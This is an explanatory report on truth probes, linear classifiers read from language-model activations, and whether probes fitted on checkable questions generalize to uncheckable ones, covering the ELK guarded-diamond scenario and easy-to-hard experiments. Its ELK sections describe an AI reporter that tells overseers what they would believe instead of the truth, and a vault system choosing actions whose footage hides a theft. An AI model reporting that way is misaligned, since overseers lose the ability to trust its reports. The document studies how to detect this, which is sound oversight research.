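# Generalizing truth probes from questions people can check to questions they cannot

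## Truth probes and the questions people cannot check

A truth probe is a small classifier that scores how likely a statement is to be true, using the numbers a language model computes internally while processing the statement. Researchers fit probes on statements they already know to be true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France". Probes would be more useful on claims that nobody available can check, but it is not settled whether they still track truth on those claims.

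### Activations and layers

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every list, partly by mixing in information from earlier tokens, and the model predicts the next token from the last layer's output. The lists at each stage are called the model's activations. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in detail. This open model has 32 layers, each of which produces 4,096 numbers per token.

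A list of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and most probing terms come from this geometric picture. Researchers usually take the point for the last token of the statement, often the full stop, because only that position can carry information from the whole sentence. They also have to pick a layer, which affects the probe's accuracy. When Poulis and colleagues fitted a probe at every layer, probes for simple facts about cities were almost perfect from layer 4 on, while probes for arithmetic equations became accurate only at much deeper layers.

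### Fitting a linear probe

To fit a probe, a researcher collects statements with known labels (1 for true, 0 for false), runs each one through the model and records its activation at the chosen layer. These labelled activations are the fitting data. The language model itself stays unchanged. A linear probe is a single list of weights, w, with one weight for each number in the activation h, and its score for a statement is the weighted sum

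w · h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d

where d is the length of the list. Researchers commonly subtract the average activation of the fitting data first, so that h measures how a statement departs from the average. Geometrically, w is a direction in activation space, and the probe ranks statements by how far along that direction they lie.

Most experiments choose w in one of two ways. Logistic regression turns the score into a probability,

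p = σ(w · h), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

and then searches for the w that makes the following sum over all labelled statements as small as possible:

−Σᵢ [ yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ]

Here yᵢ is the label of statement i, and pᵢ is the probability the probe gives it. A confident mistake adds far more to the sum than a confident correct answer, which adds almost nothing, so minimizing the sum moves w towards directions that separate the two groups cleanly.

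Difference-in-means needs no search at all. It sets

w = μ₁ − μ₀

where μ₁ is the average activation of the true statements and μ₀ that of the false ones. The probe direction simply points from the middle of one cloud of points to the middle of the other.

Difference-in-means and logistic regression can give different directions from the same data. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) describes when this happens, and a toy version uses activations of only two numbers. Suppose truth shifts an activation by (1, 0) and falsehood by (−1, 0). Suppose also that an unrelated property shifts it, by (1, 1) if the statement is about Europe and by (−1, −1) if it isn't. The true statements are then at (2, 1) and (0, −1), and the false ones at (0, 1) and (−2, −1). Difference-in-means gives (2, 0), which is exactly the line along which truth moves the activations. Logistic regression gives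 the direction (1, −1), which cancels the effect of the Europe property, so both true statements score 1 and both false ones score −1. It classifies these four points better, but its direction is a compromise between finding truth and avoiding interference from the other property.

Marks and Tegmark tested whether difference-in-means or logistic regression finds a direction with more effect on a model's output. They fitted both kinds of probe on statements about cities, then added each probe's direction to the activations of LLaMA-2-13B while the model judged false statements about Spanish vocabulary. On their scale, 0 means the addition changed nothing and 1 means the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones. Difference-in-means scored 0.77 and logistic regression 0.13, although the two probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well. In the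 larger 70B model, the scores were nearly equal (0.58 and 0.55), so these results don't show that either method is better in general.

Some probes use two activations per question, one from each text in a contrast pair. A contrast pair is the same question given to the model twice with opposite answers attached, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) uses these pairs to fit probes without labels, but they can equally be used with labels. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) concatenates the two activations and runs logistic regression on the result. The two texts in a pair differ in their last word as well as in whether they are true. To remove the effect of the last word, Burns and colleagues subtract the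 average "Yes" activation from the activation of each "Yes" text, and do the same for "No".

### Where the idea of a truth direction came from

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network on a language model's activations to distinguish true statements from false ones. On topics absent from its training data, its average accuracy was 71% to 83%, depending on the language model. Because the network was not linear, this result did not by itself indicate that the model represents truth as a direction in its activations. Marks and Tegmark presented evidence for such a direction later that year. In the larger LLaMA-2 models, a linear probe trained only on comparisons between numbers was more than 95% accurate on statements about Spanish vocabulary.

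Azaria and Mitchell guessed that language models represent truth because it helps them predict text, since a text that says the sun orbits the Earth is more likely to go on to correct a misconception. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, later reproduced something like this in a one-layer toy model. They trained it on text in which true statements appear with other true statements, and false ones with other false ones. The model first memorised individual facts, and over a longer period of training its activations came to separate true from false along a line, which improved its predictions. A truth direction can arise this way, but nobody has shown that this is the main way it arises in large models. The direction also looks less universal than it did in 2023. Poulis and colleagues find it reliable mostly for recalled facts,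 and much weaker when judging a statement takes several steps of counting or arithmetic.

### Scoring a probe

The usual measure of a probe is its AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". One can forget the curve. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, and Grolleau, Tibshirani and Chen (2025), in *powerROC*, show how to estimate it by counting pairs. Say a probe gives two true statements the scores 0.9 and 0.4, and two false statements 0.6 and 0.1. That makes four pairs of a true statement with a false one:

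| True statement | False statement | Correct order? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | yes |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | yes |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | no |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | yes |

Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Accuracy, unlike AUROC, depends on the threshold between "true" and "false". With a threshold of 0.5, the probe classifies only two of the four statements correctly.

An AUROC of 1 means a perfect ranking and 0.5 means guessing. A probe with an AUROC far below 0.5 is still using information about the statements, because guessing would not rank them consistently backwards. Poulis and colleagues fitted probes from layers 4 to 10 on plain statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and found that their AUROC was close to 0 on statements containing "not". The probes separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly but ranked the false ones higher. A probe that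 tracked how closely a city and a country are associated would produce this result, and Marks and Tegmark had earlier named "close association" as a feature that a probe could pick up instead of truth.

Measured AUROCs are somewhat noisy because test sets are finite. The formula in *powerROC* gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.02 for an AUROC of 0.87 measured on 1,000 statements, half of them true.

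An AUROC on its own does not tell how much better the probe could have done. For that, many studies report the gap recovered:

gap recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the score of a poor method and the ceiling is the score of a very good one, measured in either accuracy or AUROC. A method recovers 0% of the gap between them if it only matches the floor and 100% if it matches the ceiling.

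Each study sets its own floor and ceiling, which makes the percentages hard to compare. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, train a strong model on labels from a weaker one. Their floor is the weak model's own performance, and their ceiling is the strong model trained on correct labels. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, train models on easy questions and test them on hard ones. Their floor is the same model with no training examples, and their ceiling is the model trained on labelled hard questions. For Mallen and colleagues, the floor is the AUROC of a probe fitted to systematically wrong labels, and the ceiling is the AUROC of a probe fitted to correct labels.

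Hase and colleagues use the untrained strong model as the floor because it may already be well ahead of a weak supervisor. The choice of floor can change the result substantially. In a hypothetical experiment where the weak supervisor is right 60% of the time, the untrained strong model 75% and the trained one 80%, with a ceiling of 85%, the gap recovered is 80% if the weak supervisor is the floor and 50% if the untrained model is.

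The ratio is also misleading when the floor and ceiling are close together. On a dataset about capital cities, Mallen and colleagues found a floor of 0.89 and a ceiling of 0.93, and their logistic-regression probe had a recovery of −93% of the gap. That corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.85, which is a decent ranking.

### Labels for some questions, probes for others

Suppose an engineering firm asks an AI system whether a planned change to a power grid's control software could set off a chain of failures. The system answers no and gives a three-hundred-page argument containing hundreds of interdependent claims. The firm's engineers can check any single page, but nobody at the firm can check the whole argument in the time available. A second AI system could review it, but might share the first one's blind spots. The firm would like to fit a truth probe to the first system's activations and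 use it to score the conclusion, or the dozen claims on which the conclusion rests.

The firm needs labels to fit the probe. Its engineers can label thousands of textbook statements about circuits, voltages and code, but they cannot label the claims in the argument, which is why they wanted the probe. The supervisor is whoever provides the labels, in this case the engineers. A question is checkable if the supervisor can label it reliably, so the textbook statements are checkable questions and the claims in the argument are uncheckable ones.

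Whether a supervisor can check the answer to a question depends on their knowledge, time and money. Hase and colleagues list several things that can make a question hard to label, such as needing a specialist to answer it or having a reliable method that is too expensive to use. They also report that even people with or working towards a PhD can be wrong as often as 40% of the time on sufficiently specialised physics problems with objective answers.

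An alternative to probing is to train the system to give answers that its supervisors rate highly. Burns, Ye and colleagues object that such training can also reward errors the supervisors fail to notice, and supervisors will miss errors most often on the questions they cannot check. A probe uses the activations behind the system's output instead of the output itself. Mallen and colleagues point out that even a probe no more accurate than the experts or the system's own answers helps if it makes mistakes on different questions.

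Researchers cannot test a probe on truly uncheckable questions, because nobody has the answers to score it against. Instead, they take questions with known answers and divide them into easy and hard by some stated measure. They fit the probe on the easy questions and use the labels of the hard ones only for scoring. Mallen and colleagues, for example, count the easiest quarter of a dataset as easy and the hardest quarter as hard, and for sums such as 37 + 15 they measure difficulty by the size of the smaller number. Hase and colleagues use school grade level, among other measures.

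A good score on checkable questions doesn't show whether a probe has learned the truth or the supervisor's beliefs, because the two coincide on those questions. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that the simple, uncontroversial statements they use cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed".

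## Why the same labels fit both the truth and what the supervisor believes

The worry that labels cannot separate the truth from what the supervisor believes predates most research on truth probes. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set it out in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research organisation. They reason about a hypothetical AI system and report no experiments, but a truth probe is a simple case of the device they analyse.

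### The guarded diamond

An AI system runs a vault that holds a diamond. The vault has so many sensors, locks and traps that nobody can work out what a long sequence of the system's actions will do. The core of the system is a predictor, a network trained to take a camera's recent footage and a proposed sequence of actions and predict what the camera would record next. The system runs many sequences through the predictor and carries out the one whose predicted footage people would rate highest.

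One of those sequences might let a thief swap the diamond for a convincing fake. The predicted footage looks perfect, so the system may well choose that sequence. But to predict the footage correctly, the predictor must have represented the swap somewhere in its computation. To extract that information, Christiano and colleagues add a reporter, a second output that branches off the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" A linear truth probe is about the simplest possible reporter.

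The obvious way to train a reporter is to use labels from scenes people understand, as the engineering firm planned to do for its probe. In these scenes, for example, a weak AI system might run the vault, and any tampering would be crude enough to spot. People then hope the reporter also answers correctly about plans they can't follow.

### Two reporters that agree on every label

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would both answer every training question correctly. They picture the predictor and the person who labels the scenes as two Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables in which arrows show what depends on what. Given the values of some variables, one can calculate the probabilities of the others' values. The person's net might have one variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault", "in a thief's bag" and "abroad". The predictor's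 net might instead have a variable for every point in space, giving what is at that point.

The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into the person's. To say where the diamond is, it searches points in space until it finds the diamond, then reports which of the person's categories that point falls under. The human simulator ignores nearly everything the predictor has computed and answers with what a person would conclude from the footage and the actions alone. On easy scenes people reach the right conclusion, so the two reporters agree. In the scene with the convincing fake, the direct translator answers "No" and the human simulator answers "Yes". *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) still uses both terms.

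Rewarding reporters whose answers vary more does not reliably select the direct translator. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which reviews 197 entries to a contest for solutions, describes two worlds with identical footage, one where the diamond is safe and one where a thief has taken it. The human simulator has to give the same answer in both, while the direct translator can give different ones, so some entrants proposed rewarding variation. The center's counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among the stories a person would find plausible. Its answers vary a great deal but give no information about whether the diamond is safe.

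### Why training might produce the human simulator

People label a scene according to what they conclude about it. Whenever someone mislabels a scene, the human simulator reproduces the mistake, and the direct translator is penalized for its correct answer. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a formal version of this. In its model, an evaluator rewards answers that match its own best guess, and an agent is called robustly capable if it earns the highest possible expected reward however the circumstances change. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and those mistakes are learnable, every robustly capable agent simulates the evaluator.

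They also proved a result for perfect labels. If the evaluator is always right during training but would make mistakes in some situation outside it, a training method that doesn't favor any robustly capable agent over another may produce the simulator. The theorem doesn't establish how likely this is. It also doesn't apply directly to linear probes, because they fall far short of robust capability and the methods for fitting them favor some solutions that match the labels over others.

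Much of the 2021 report is about preferences for some kinds of reporter over others, because these decide which reporter training produces when both match every label. A preference for simple reporters favors the direct translator only if converting the predictor's concepts into human ones is simpler than modeling how a person reasons, as the human simulator must. The model of the person has a fixed size, but translation can become more complex as the predictor grows, so this preference can end up favoring the human simulator.

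Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The people in this world see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and explain the counts in terms of objects that move and collide. The direct translator must contain the exact pattern of cells for each kind of object, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells. The human simulator needs only the rules by which people expect objects to behave, and their length grows more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the simulator is the shorter program.

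"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" treats a preference for fast reporters as more promising, because the direct translator can reuse the predictor's work in figuring out what is happening in the vault. Its counterexample is a thief who first rigs the camera so that it can never show a theft, and only later decides whether to steal the diamond. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, even though its actual fate is still open. A reporter under pressure to answer early can stop there and say the diamond is safe. The paper leaves open the possibility that a cleverly chosen training set would give the direct translator a decisive speed advantage.

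A reporter may also not need its own model of people. A predictor that has to forecast a world with people in it already contains one, and the reporter could use that model's output. The 2021 report discusses this possibility only briefly because it treats a reporter that models people by itself as the harder case. For truth probes, this possibility is the more important one. A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations and cannot simulate anyone, so it can track the supervisor's belief only if the language model has already computed that belief.

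### Two replies on behalf of linear probes

A linear probe is too simple to simulate a person, which is often a reason for optimism. But trusting the probe for this reason assumes that the activations don't already represent the supervisor's belief in an easily readable form. Christiano and colleagues raise this concern even for the easiest case, where a single unit in the network seems to stand for "there is a diamond" but might instead stand for "a person thinks there is a diamond".

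There is evidence that language models represent other people's beliefs in a form that probes can read. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) used stories in which a character believes something false. Linear probes on the activations of two fairly small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, could read both what the character believed and what was true. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), shifting the activations along these directions changed the models' performance, even on tasks other than the one used to fit the probe, and such representations become more reliable in larger models. But a short story spells out what its character has seen. To represent what the firm's engineers would believe about a three-hundred-page argument, a model would have to infer a lot about the engineers, and it is unclear why it would do so unprompted.

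Another reply is that both features may be present, but truth is easier to read because a model can use the truth of a statement in many more predictions than a particular supervisor's opinion. The 2024 experiments give this some support, since the representations found in them matched the actual state of affairs more closely than the character's belief. But a model that learns from human writing also benefits from representing what writers commonly believe.

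A small calculation shows what this reply needs. Suppose truth shifts an activation by a along one axis (or by −a if the statement is false), and the supervisor's belief shifts it by b or −b along another axis at right angles. If every label is correct, the true statements in the fitting data are at (a, b) and the false ones at (−a, −b). Difference-in-means gives w = (2a, 2b), which is a mixture of the two features. Logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights points the same way, because all the fitting data lie on that line. Now take a hard statement that is true although the supervisor thinks it false. Its activation is (a, −b), and its score is

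w · h = 2a² − 2b²

With a = 2 and b = 1 the score is 6 and the probe is right, but with a = 1 and b = 2 the score is −6 and the probe's answer matches the supervisor's belief instead of the truth. So the reply relies on two assumptions that the labels cannot establish: that truth shifts the activations more than the supervisor's belief does, and that this remains so on hard questions.

### An invented example

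To see the effect of wrong labels, suppose the firm's engineers label 1,000 easy statements and get 20 wrong, all because they assume that two backup systems never fail together. These 20 statements are about backups that share a power supply. Suppose also that the language model's activations contain one direction that follows the truth perfectly and another that follows the engineers' beliefs perfectly. Finally, suppose there are 200 hard questions about the real grid, where shared power supplies are much more common, and the engineers would get 80 of the questions wrong.

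| | Truth direction | Supervisor's-belief direction |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the 1,000 easy labels | 980 | 1,000 |
| Agreement after removing the 20 wrong labels | 980 of 980 | 980 of 980 |
| Agreement after correcting the 20 wrong labels | 1,000 | 980 |
| Correct answers to the 200 hard questions | 200 | 120 |

The belief direction scores slightly better on the engineers' labels, at 100% against 98% for the truth direction. On the hard questions, however, its accuracy is 60%, while the truth direction's is 100%. Testing on more statements labelled by the same engineers would not help, because the same mistake would affect those labels too.

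Removing the 20 wrong labels makes the truth and belief directions fit the data equally well, but the two still differ on 80 of the 200 hard questions. The resulting probe then depends on how the model represents the two features and on which solutions the fitting method favours, as in the calculation with a and b.

Correcting the wrong labels helps more than removing them. If a colleague who knows about the shared power supplies fixes all 20, the truth direction fits the labels better than the belief direction does. Christiano and colleagues consider a similar strategy for the vault, in which a person operates it, tries to fool the other people watching, and then labels what really happened. This defeats a reporter that simulates the people watching, but not one that simulates a better-informed person who would think of every trick the operator could devise. Similarly, a direction that follows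 the colleague's beliefs would also fit all 1,000 corrected labels, and it would be wrong wherever the colleague is. Better labels leave fewer questions on which truth and belief differ, but some remain as long as there are questions that nobody at the firm can answer.

Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a blog post for general readers, points out that after a single wrong label, "tell the truth" no longer fits all the examples. Fitting a model also involves preferences, though, and a strong enough preference for the truth can outweigh a few wrong labels. Christiano and colleagues call the number of errors a method can tolerate its margin of error. If 10,000 examples are enough to train the direct translator, they think an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 would be safe. They also suggest penalising an answer only when people are confident that another is clearly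 better, and rechecking labels with an unusually large influence on the reporter. They expect wrong labels to be easier to deal with than the tie between the truth and what the supervisor believes.

The engineers' error rate of 2% is 200 times 1 in 10,000. But the report is about powerful reporters, which could learn an exception for every mistake. A linear probe can reproduce the 20 errors only if some direction in the activations happens to separate them from the other statements.

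### What else a probe might track

The supervisor's belief is one of several targets that can coincide with the truth on the fitting data.

| Target | What the probe's score would follow | Where it departs from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Whether the statement is true | Nowhere |
| The model's own judgement | The answer that the model's information best supports | Where the model is ignorant or mistaken |
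| The supervisor's belief | The answer the supervisor would give | Where the supervisor is wrong |
| The model's coming output | The answer the model is about to give | Where that answer is false |
| The answer the situation calls for | The answer that the instructions or the role require | Where they require a falsehood |
| Another salient feature | Some other prominent property of the text | Where that property and truth come apart |

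A probe has access only to the model's activations, so at best it can recover the model's own judgement. Friedl and colleagues similarly distinguish a truthful answer, which matches the world, from an honest one, which is the most probable answer given the agent's own picture of the world. They prove that the two coincide in suitable environments if the agent is capable enough and has enough information. Outside those conditions, a probe that reads the model's judgement perfectly can still give a false answer.

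A capable model answers most easy questions correctly, so correct labels for those questions also mostly match what the model is about to output. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that a probe fitted where the model answers truthfully could find either the correct answer or the upcoming output, and they use models finetuned to make errors to separate the two.

The answer a situation calls for can differ from both the truth and the model's output, since a model does not always do what the situation requires. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) isolates the required answer with a game in which a model should tell an ally a secret and tell a rival the opposite. On the ally's questions, the truth and the required answer are identical. Jayabahu proves that a probe fitted only on those questions will have exactly opposite rankings on the rival's questions, depending on whether one takes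 it to measure the truth or the required answer.

Many features other than truth can be salient. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that its truth probes may track how coherent or likely a text is. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* describes methods that use no labels and end up predicting a prominent feature other than truth.

Researchers can rule out many of these rivals by improving the data used to fit the probe. If they suspect that the probe tracks how likely a text is, they can add unlikely truths and likely falsehoods. If they suspect that it tracks the model's output, they can add questions that the model answers wrongly. Ruling out the supervisor's beliefs is harder because it requires correct labels that contradict those beliefs, which the supervisor cannot knowingly supply. Someone else who knows the answers would have to supply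 them, and no such person is available for uncheckable questions.

### The argument in five premises

The argument that a probe fitted on checkable questions will also work on uncheckable ones needs five premises:

1. The model represents the answer to the uncheckable question.
2. It represents that answer along the direction that works on checkable questions.
3. The reading stays correct where the model's output repeats the supervisor's errors.
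4. The fitting data pick out the truth and not one of its rivals.
5. Tests on questions with known answers are a good guide to questions without them.

For the firm, premise 1 means that the AI system's activations encode whether the software change could set off a chain of failures. If the system has never computed this, a probe cannot detect it. Premise 2 is the further assumption that the activations encode this along the same direction as the truth of a textbook statement about voltages.

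Premise 1 can hold even when premise 2 fails. Poulis and colleagues fitted a probe on a simple task that involves counting facts and tested it on a more complex one, where its AUROC was 0.57, barely better than guessing. A probe fitted on the complex task itself reached 0.82, so the activations contained the information, but the direction from the simpler task missed most of it.

Premise 3 is about what the system has learned to say. Suppose its training rewarded answers the engineers approved of, so it now repeats their mistake about backups. The firm still needs the probe to give the right answer. Mallen and colleagues treat this as a separate requirement from working on harder questions, and a probe could meet either one without the other. For example, it might work on hard questions while the system answers truthfully, but fail even on easy questions once the system starts repeating errors.

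Premise 4 concerns which direction the fitting procedure finds. In the invented example, a direction exists that answers all 200 hard questions correctly and fits every correct easy label, so premises 1 and 2 hold. The firm can still end up with the belief direction, because the belief direction fits the firm's labels at least as well.

Premise 5 is about the evidence for the other four. Mallen and colleagues relate their tests to sandwiching, in which the model knows more than its supervisors and less than the experts who score the method. The firm has no such experts for the grid, so it has to assume that the questions nobody can answer do not differ from the tested ones in a way that affects the probe.

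## From easy questions to hard ones when the labels are correct

Premises 1 and 2 are that the language model represents the answers to hard questions, and that it does so along the same direction that works on easy ones. Researchers can test both without supervisor error by fitting a probe on easy questions with correct labels and scoring it on hard questions with known answers. This setting is favourable because it also excludes models that err on purpose and texts with distracting features. Even so, the results range from almost full transfer to almost none, partly because researchers mean different things by "hard".

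### What makes a question hard

The engineering firm wants a probe because its AI system's argument is too hard for the engineers to check. Whether the probe can help depends on how hard the question is for the system, which can differ from how hard it is for people. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* that language models can struggle with tasks that people find easy, such as counting. A probe is most useful on questions that are hard for the engineers and easy for the system. If a question is hard for both, the activations may not contain the answer.

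A question can be hard for a model because the model lacks a fact. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) fitted linear probes to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. On 45 pairs of statements about well-known facts, such as capitals and chemical symbols, a probe reached an AUROC of 0.989. On 250 pairs from CounterFact, a dataset with many obscure facts, a probe fitted on CounterFact itself reached 0.854. That is good given that the model could complete only 64 of 200 CounterFact sentences correctly, perhaps because judging a statement is easier than producing the missing word. Missing knowledge may not explain the whole drop, since CounterFact also covers different kinds of facts from the other set.

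A question can also be hard because it takes many steps, even if each step is easy. The firm's three-hundred-page argument is hard partly for this reason.

Other questions have no settled answer. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collects 500 unanswered questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The best model tested gave answers that passed automated screening on 15% of the questions, and people confirmed some of these answers as correct. An unsolved question may still have a true answer, but nobody can score a probe on it yet. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) labels a statement "neither" when a model's knowledge supports neither it nor its negation. An ordinary truth probe has to rank such statements somewhere between true and false. The experiments in the rest of this section avoid both problems by using questions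 with agreed answers.

### How researchers measure difficulty

Hase and colleagues used seven measures of difficulty. The table gives the cutoffs they chose, with questions in between counted as medium.

| Measure | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| School grade, for science questions | Grades 3 to 5 | Grade 8 |
| School level, for science and mathematics | High school | College |
| Expert rating, from 1 to 3 | 1 | 3 |
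| Thinking skill, from remembering (1) to evaluating (5) | 1 or 2 | 4 or 5 |
| Steps in a written solution, for word problems | 2 or 3 | 6 to 11 |
| Facts to combine, for trivia questions | 1 or 2 | 4 or 5 |
| Length of the question or of the answer | Shortest 30% | Longest 30% |
| Description length | Lowest 30% | Highest 30% |

(School grade and school level are one measure applied to different datasets, and so are steps and facts. Question length and answer length count separately.)

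All of these measures approximate how hard people find a question, except description length, which measures how hard it is for models. Hase and colleagues trained four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on between 5 and 900 examples and recorded the probability each gave to the correct answer. A question has a high description length if this probability stays low on average even as the training data grows. They chose weaker models than the one under test to stand in for people who cannot label the hard questions.

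Kordi and colleagues instead used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of students together. Their students were language models. In the version they used, the probability that model j answers question i correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θⱼ − βᵢ)))

where θⱼ is the model's ability and βᵢ is the question's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If its ability is 2 units above the difficulty, the chance is 88%, and if it is 2 units below, the chance is 12%. A fitting procedure then searches for the abilities and difficulties that best explain a large table of right and wrong answers. Kordi and colleagues took theirs from a public leaderboard, which had results from more than 4,000 models for each of six datasets.

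When every model has answered every question, this version of the method ranks questions in the same order as the share of models that got them wrong. A question with a mistake in its answer key would therefore count as very hard, because good models' correct answers would be marked wrong.

Difficulty for people and difficulty for models are only loosely related. Kordi and colleagues compared their difficulty scores with several human measures using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the questions in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The highest values were 0.56, for answer length in a dataset of competition mathematics, and 0.49, for the number of steps in school word problems. Most were much lower, and in the competition dataset the number of steps had a correlation of −0.08. *RIDE* (2025) grouped 35 models' answers to 2,000 questions by how difficult people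 had rated the questions, and also found a mismatch between human ratings and model performance in mathematics.

Hase and colleagues found that accuracy fell as questions became harder by human measures. This is compatible with a weak correlation between human and model difficulty, because a group of questions can be harder on average and still contain many that are easy for a model. A test set of "hard" college questions may therefore include many of these easy ones.

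A model can represent both the answer to a question and how hard the question is for people. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, fitted linear probes to predict difficulty from the activations of 60 models. On competition mathematics questions rated by how often people solve them, the best probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the ratings. On school word problems rated by how often models solve them, the best correlation was 0.58. The two datasets also contain different questions, so the comparison does not show that models represent human difficulty better than model difficulty.

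These results matter for truth probes because they mean that hard questions can sit in a different part of activation space from easy ones. Suppose difficulty shifts the activation of every hard statement by the same amount s. The probe's score becomes

w · (h + s) = w · h + w · s

so every hard statement gains or loses the same constant. The ranking among hard statements is unchanged, and so is the AUROC. But a threshold chosen on easy statements might now put all the hard ones on the same side, which would bring accuracy down to 50% if half of them are true. A drop in accuracy on hard questions can therefore mean that the probe needs a new threshold and not a new direction.

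### Easy training data for college questions

The best-known evidence for easy-to-hard transfer comes from Hase and colleagues (2024). They used school science questions, high-school and college questions in science and mathematics, trivia questions that require combining facts, and arithmetic word problems. Their main model was Llama-2-70b, a large open model at the time. They used easy labelled questions in three ways: as up to ten examples in the prompt, to finetune a small set of added weights, and to fit a linear probe. They then calculated the share of the gap recovered on hard questions, where the gap runs from the model's accuracy without examples to its accuracy after using hard labelled questions.

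In the headline result, which comes from prompting, easy data recovers 70% to 100% of the gap. The 95% confidence intervals are wide for some datasets.

| Hard test questions | Gap recovered by prompting with easy examples |
|---|---|
| School science, by grade | 96% ± 10 |
| School science, by expert rating | 98% ± 36 |
| School science, by thinking skill | 100% ± 20 |
| College science and mathematics | 97% ± 59 |
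| Trivia that combines 4 or 5 facts | 72% ± 93 |
| Word problems with 6 to 11 steps | 79% ± 60 |

The estimates for school science are fairly precise, at least by grade. For the trivia questions, the data are compatible with no recovery. The college questions are closest to the firm's situation, and their interval runs from about 40% to well over 100%.

For the linear probe, Hase and colleagues ran the model once for each answer option, with the option attached to the question. They concatenated the last token's activations from the middle and final layers and fitted a single set of weights on 160 questions. The probe's answer is the option with the highest score. If a question's difficulty adds the same constant to every option's score, their ranking doesn't change, so a shifted threshold cannot hurt this kind of probe.

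The probe results are encouraging but less clear than those for prompting. Hase and colleagues compared three ways of using the data and named only prompting and finetuning as methods whose recovery stayed high across datasets. One reason is that the probe had little room to show a gap. When trained and tested on questions of all difficulties, it raised accuracy from 86% to 89% on school science, from 48% to 53% on high-school and college questions, and from 62% to 69% on trivia. With only 603 college questions, a single accuracy has a sampling error of about ±4 points, so a ratio of differences this small is bound to be unstable.

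They also used linear probes to compare the value of collecting easy and hard labels. If a hard label costs twice as much as an easy one, then for the same spending, a probe fitted on easy questions did better on hard questions more often than not than one fitted on hard questions. If hard labels are wrong twice as often, easy labels were the better choice for the high-school and college questions once at least 10% of the easy labels were wrong. These results support collecting easy labels in practice, but part of the advantage comes from the greater number or quality of those labels, so the results don't show that an easy label is as informative as a correct hard one.

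A recovery of 100% would be good evidence for premise 2, because labelled hard questions would then lead to no better direction than easy ones. It would be much weaker evidence for premise 1. On the mixed high-school and college questions, the probe was right 53% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among four options, so a firm that recovered the whole gap on questions like these would still have a probe that is wrong almost half the time.

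The model may also have seen the hard questions before. Hase and colleagues could not check whether the test questions had appeared in Llama-2's training text, and a college question is not hard for a model that has memorised the answer. They did rule out the simpler explanation that examples only teach the model the format of the task, because trivially simple examples in the right format did not work as well as the best real ones.

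Recovery also fell as the difference in difficulty between training and test questions grew. With prompting, replacing 8th-grade science questions with 3rd-grade ones lowered the share of the gap recovered on college questions from 74% to 57%.

### Ten levels of difficulty

Kordi and colleagues studied the effect of this distance much more closely. They sorted each of six datasets by difficulty and split it into ten equal bins. They finetuned a separate copy of a model on each bin, tested it on the other nine, and measured the change in accuracy from the original model. They repeated this for seven models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

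Improvements were usually largest when the training and test bins were close together. On MMLU-Pro, a dataset of difficult exam questions, a model trained on the easiest bin did well on neighbouring bins, but its performance fell quickly from about the middle of the difficulty scale. Some models trained on a bin far from the test bin ended up less accurate than with no finetuning. On school science, however, finetuning made little difference whichever bin was used. On word problems, the Qwen models transferred moderately well and the Llama models mostly did not.

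The MMLU-Pro result deserves the most weight because that dataset has about 1,200 questions per bin. The school science dataset has only 117 per bin, and the smallest dataset has about 76. With so few questions, measured accuracy can easily be off by 7 to 11 points, which is enough to hide moderate transfer or make it look like a loss.

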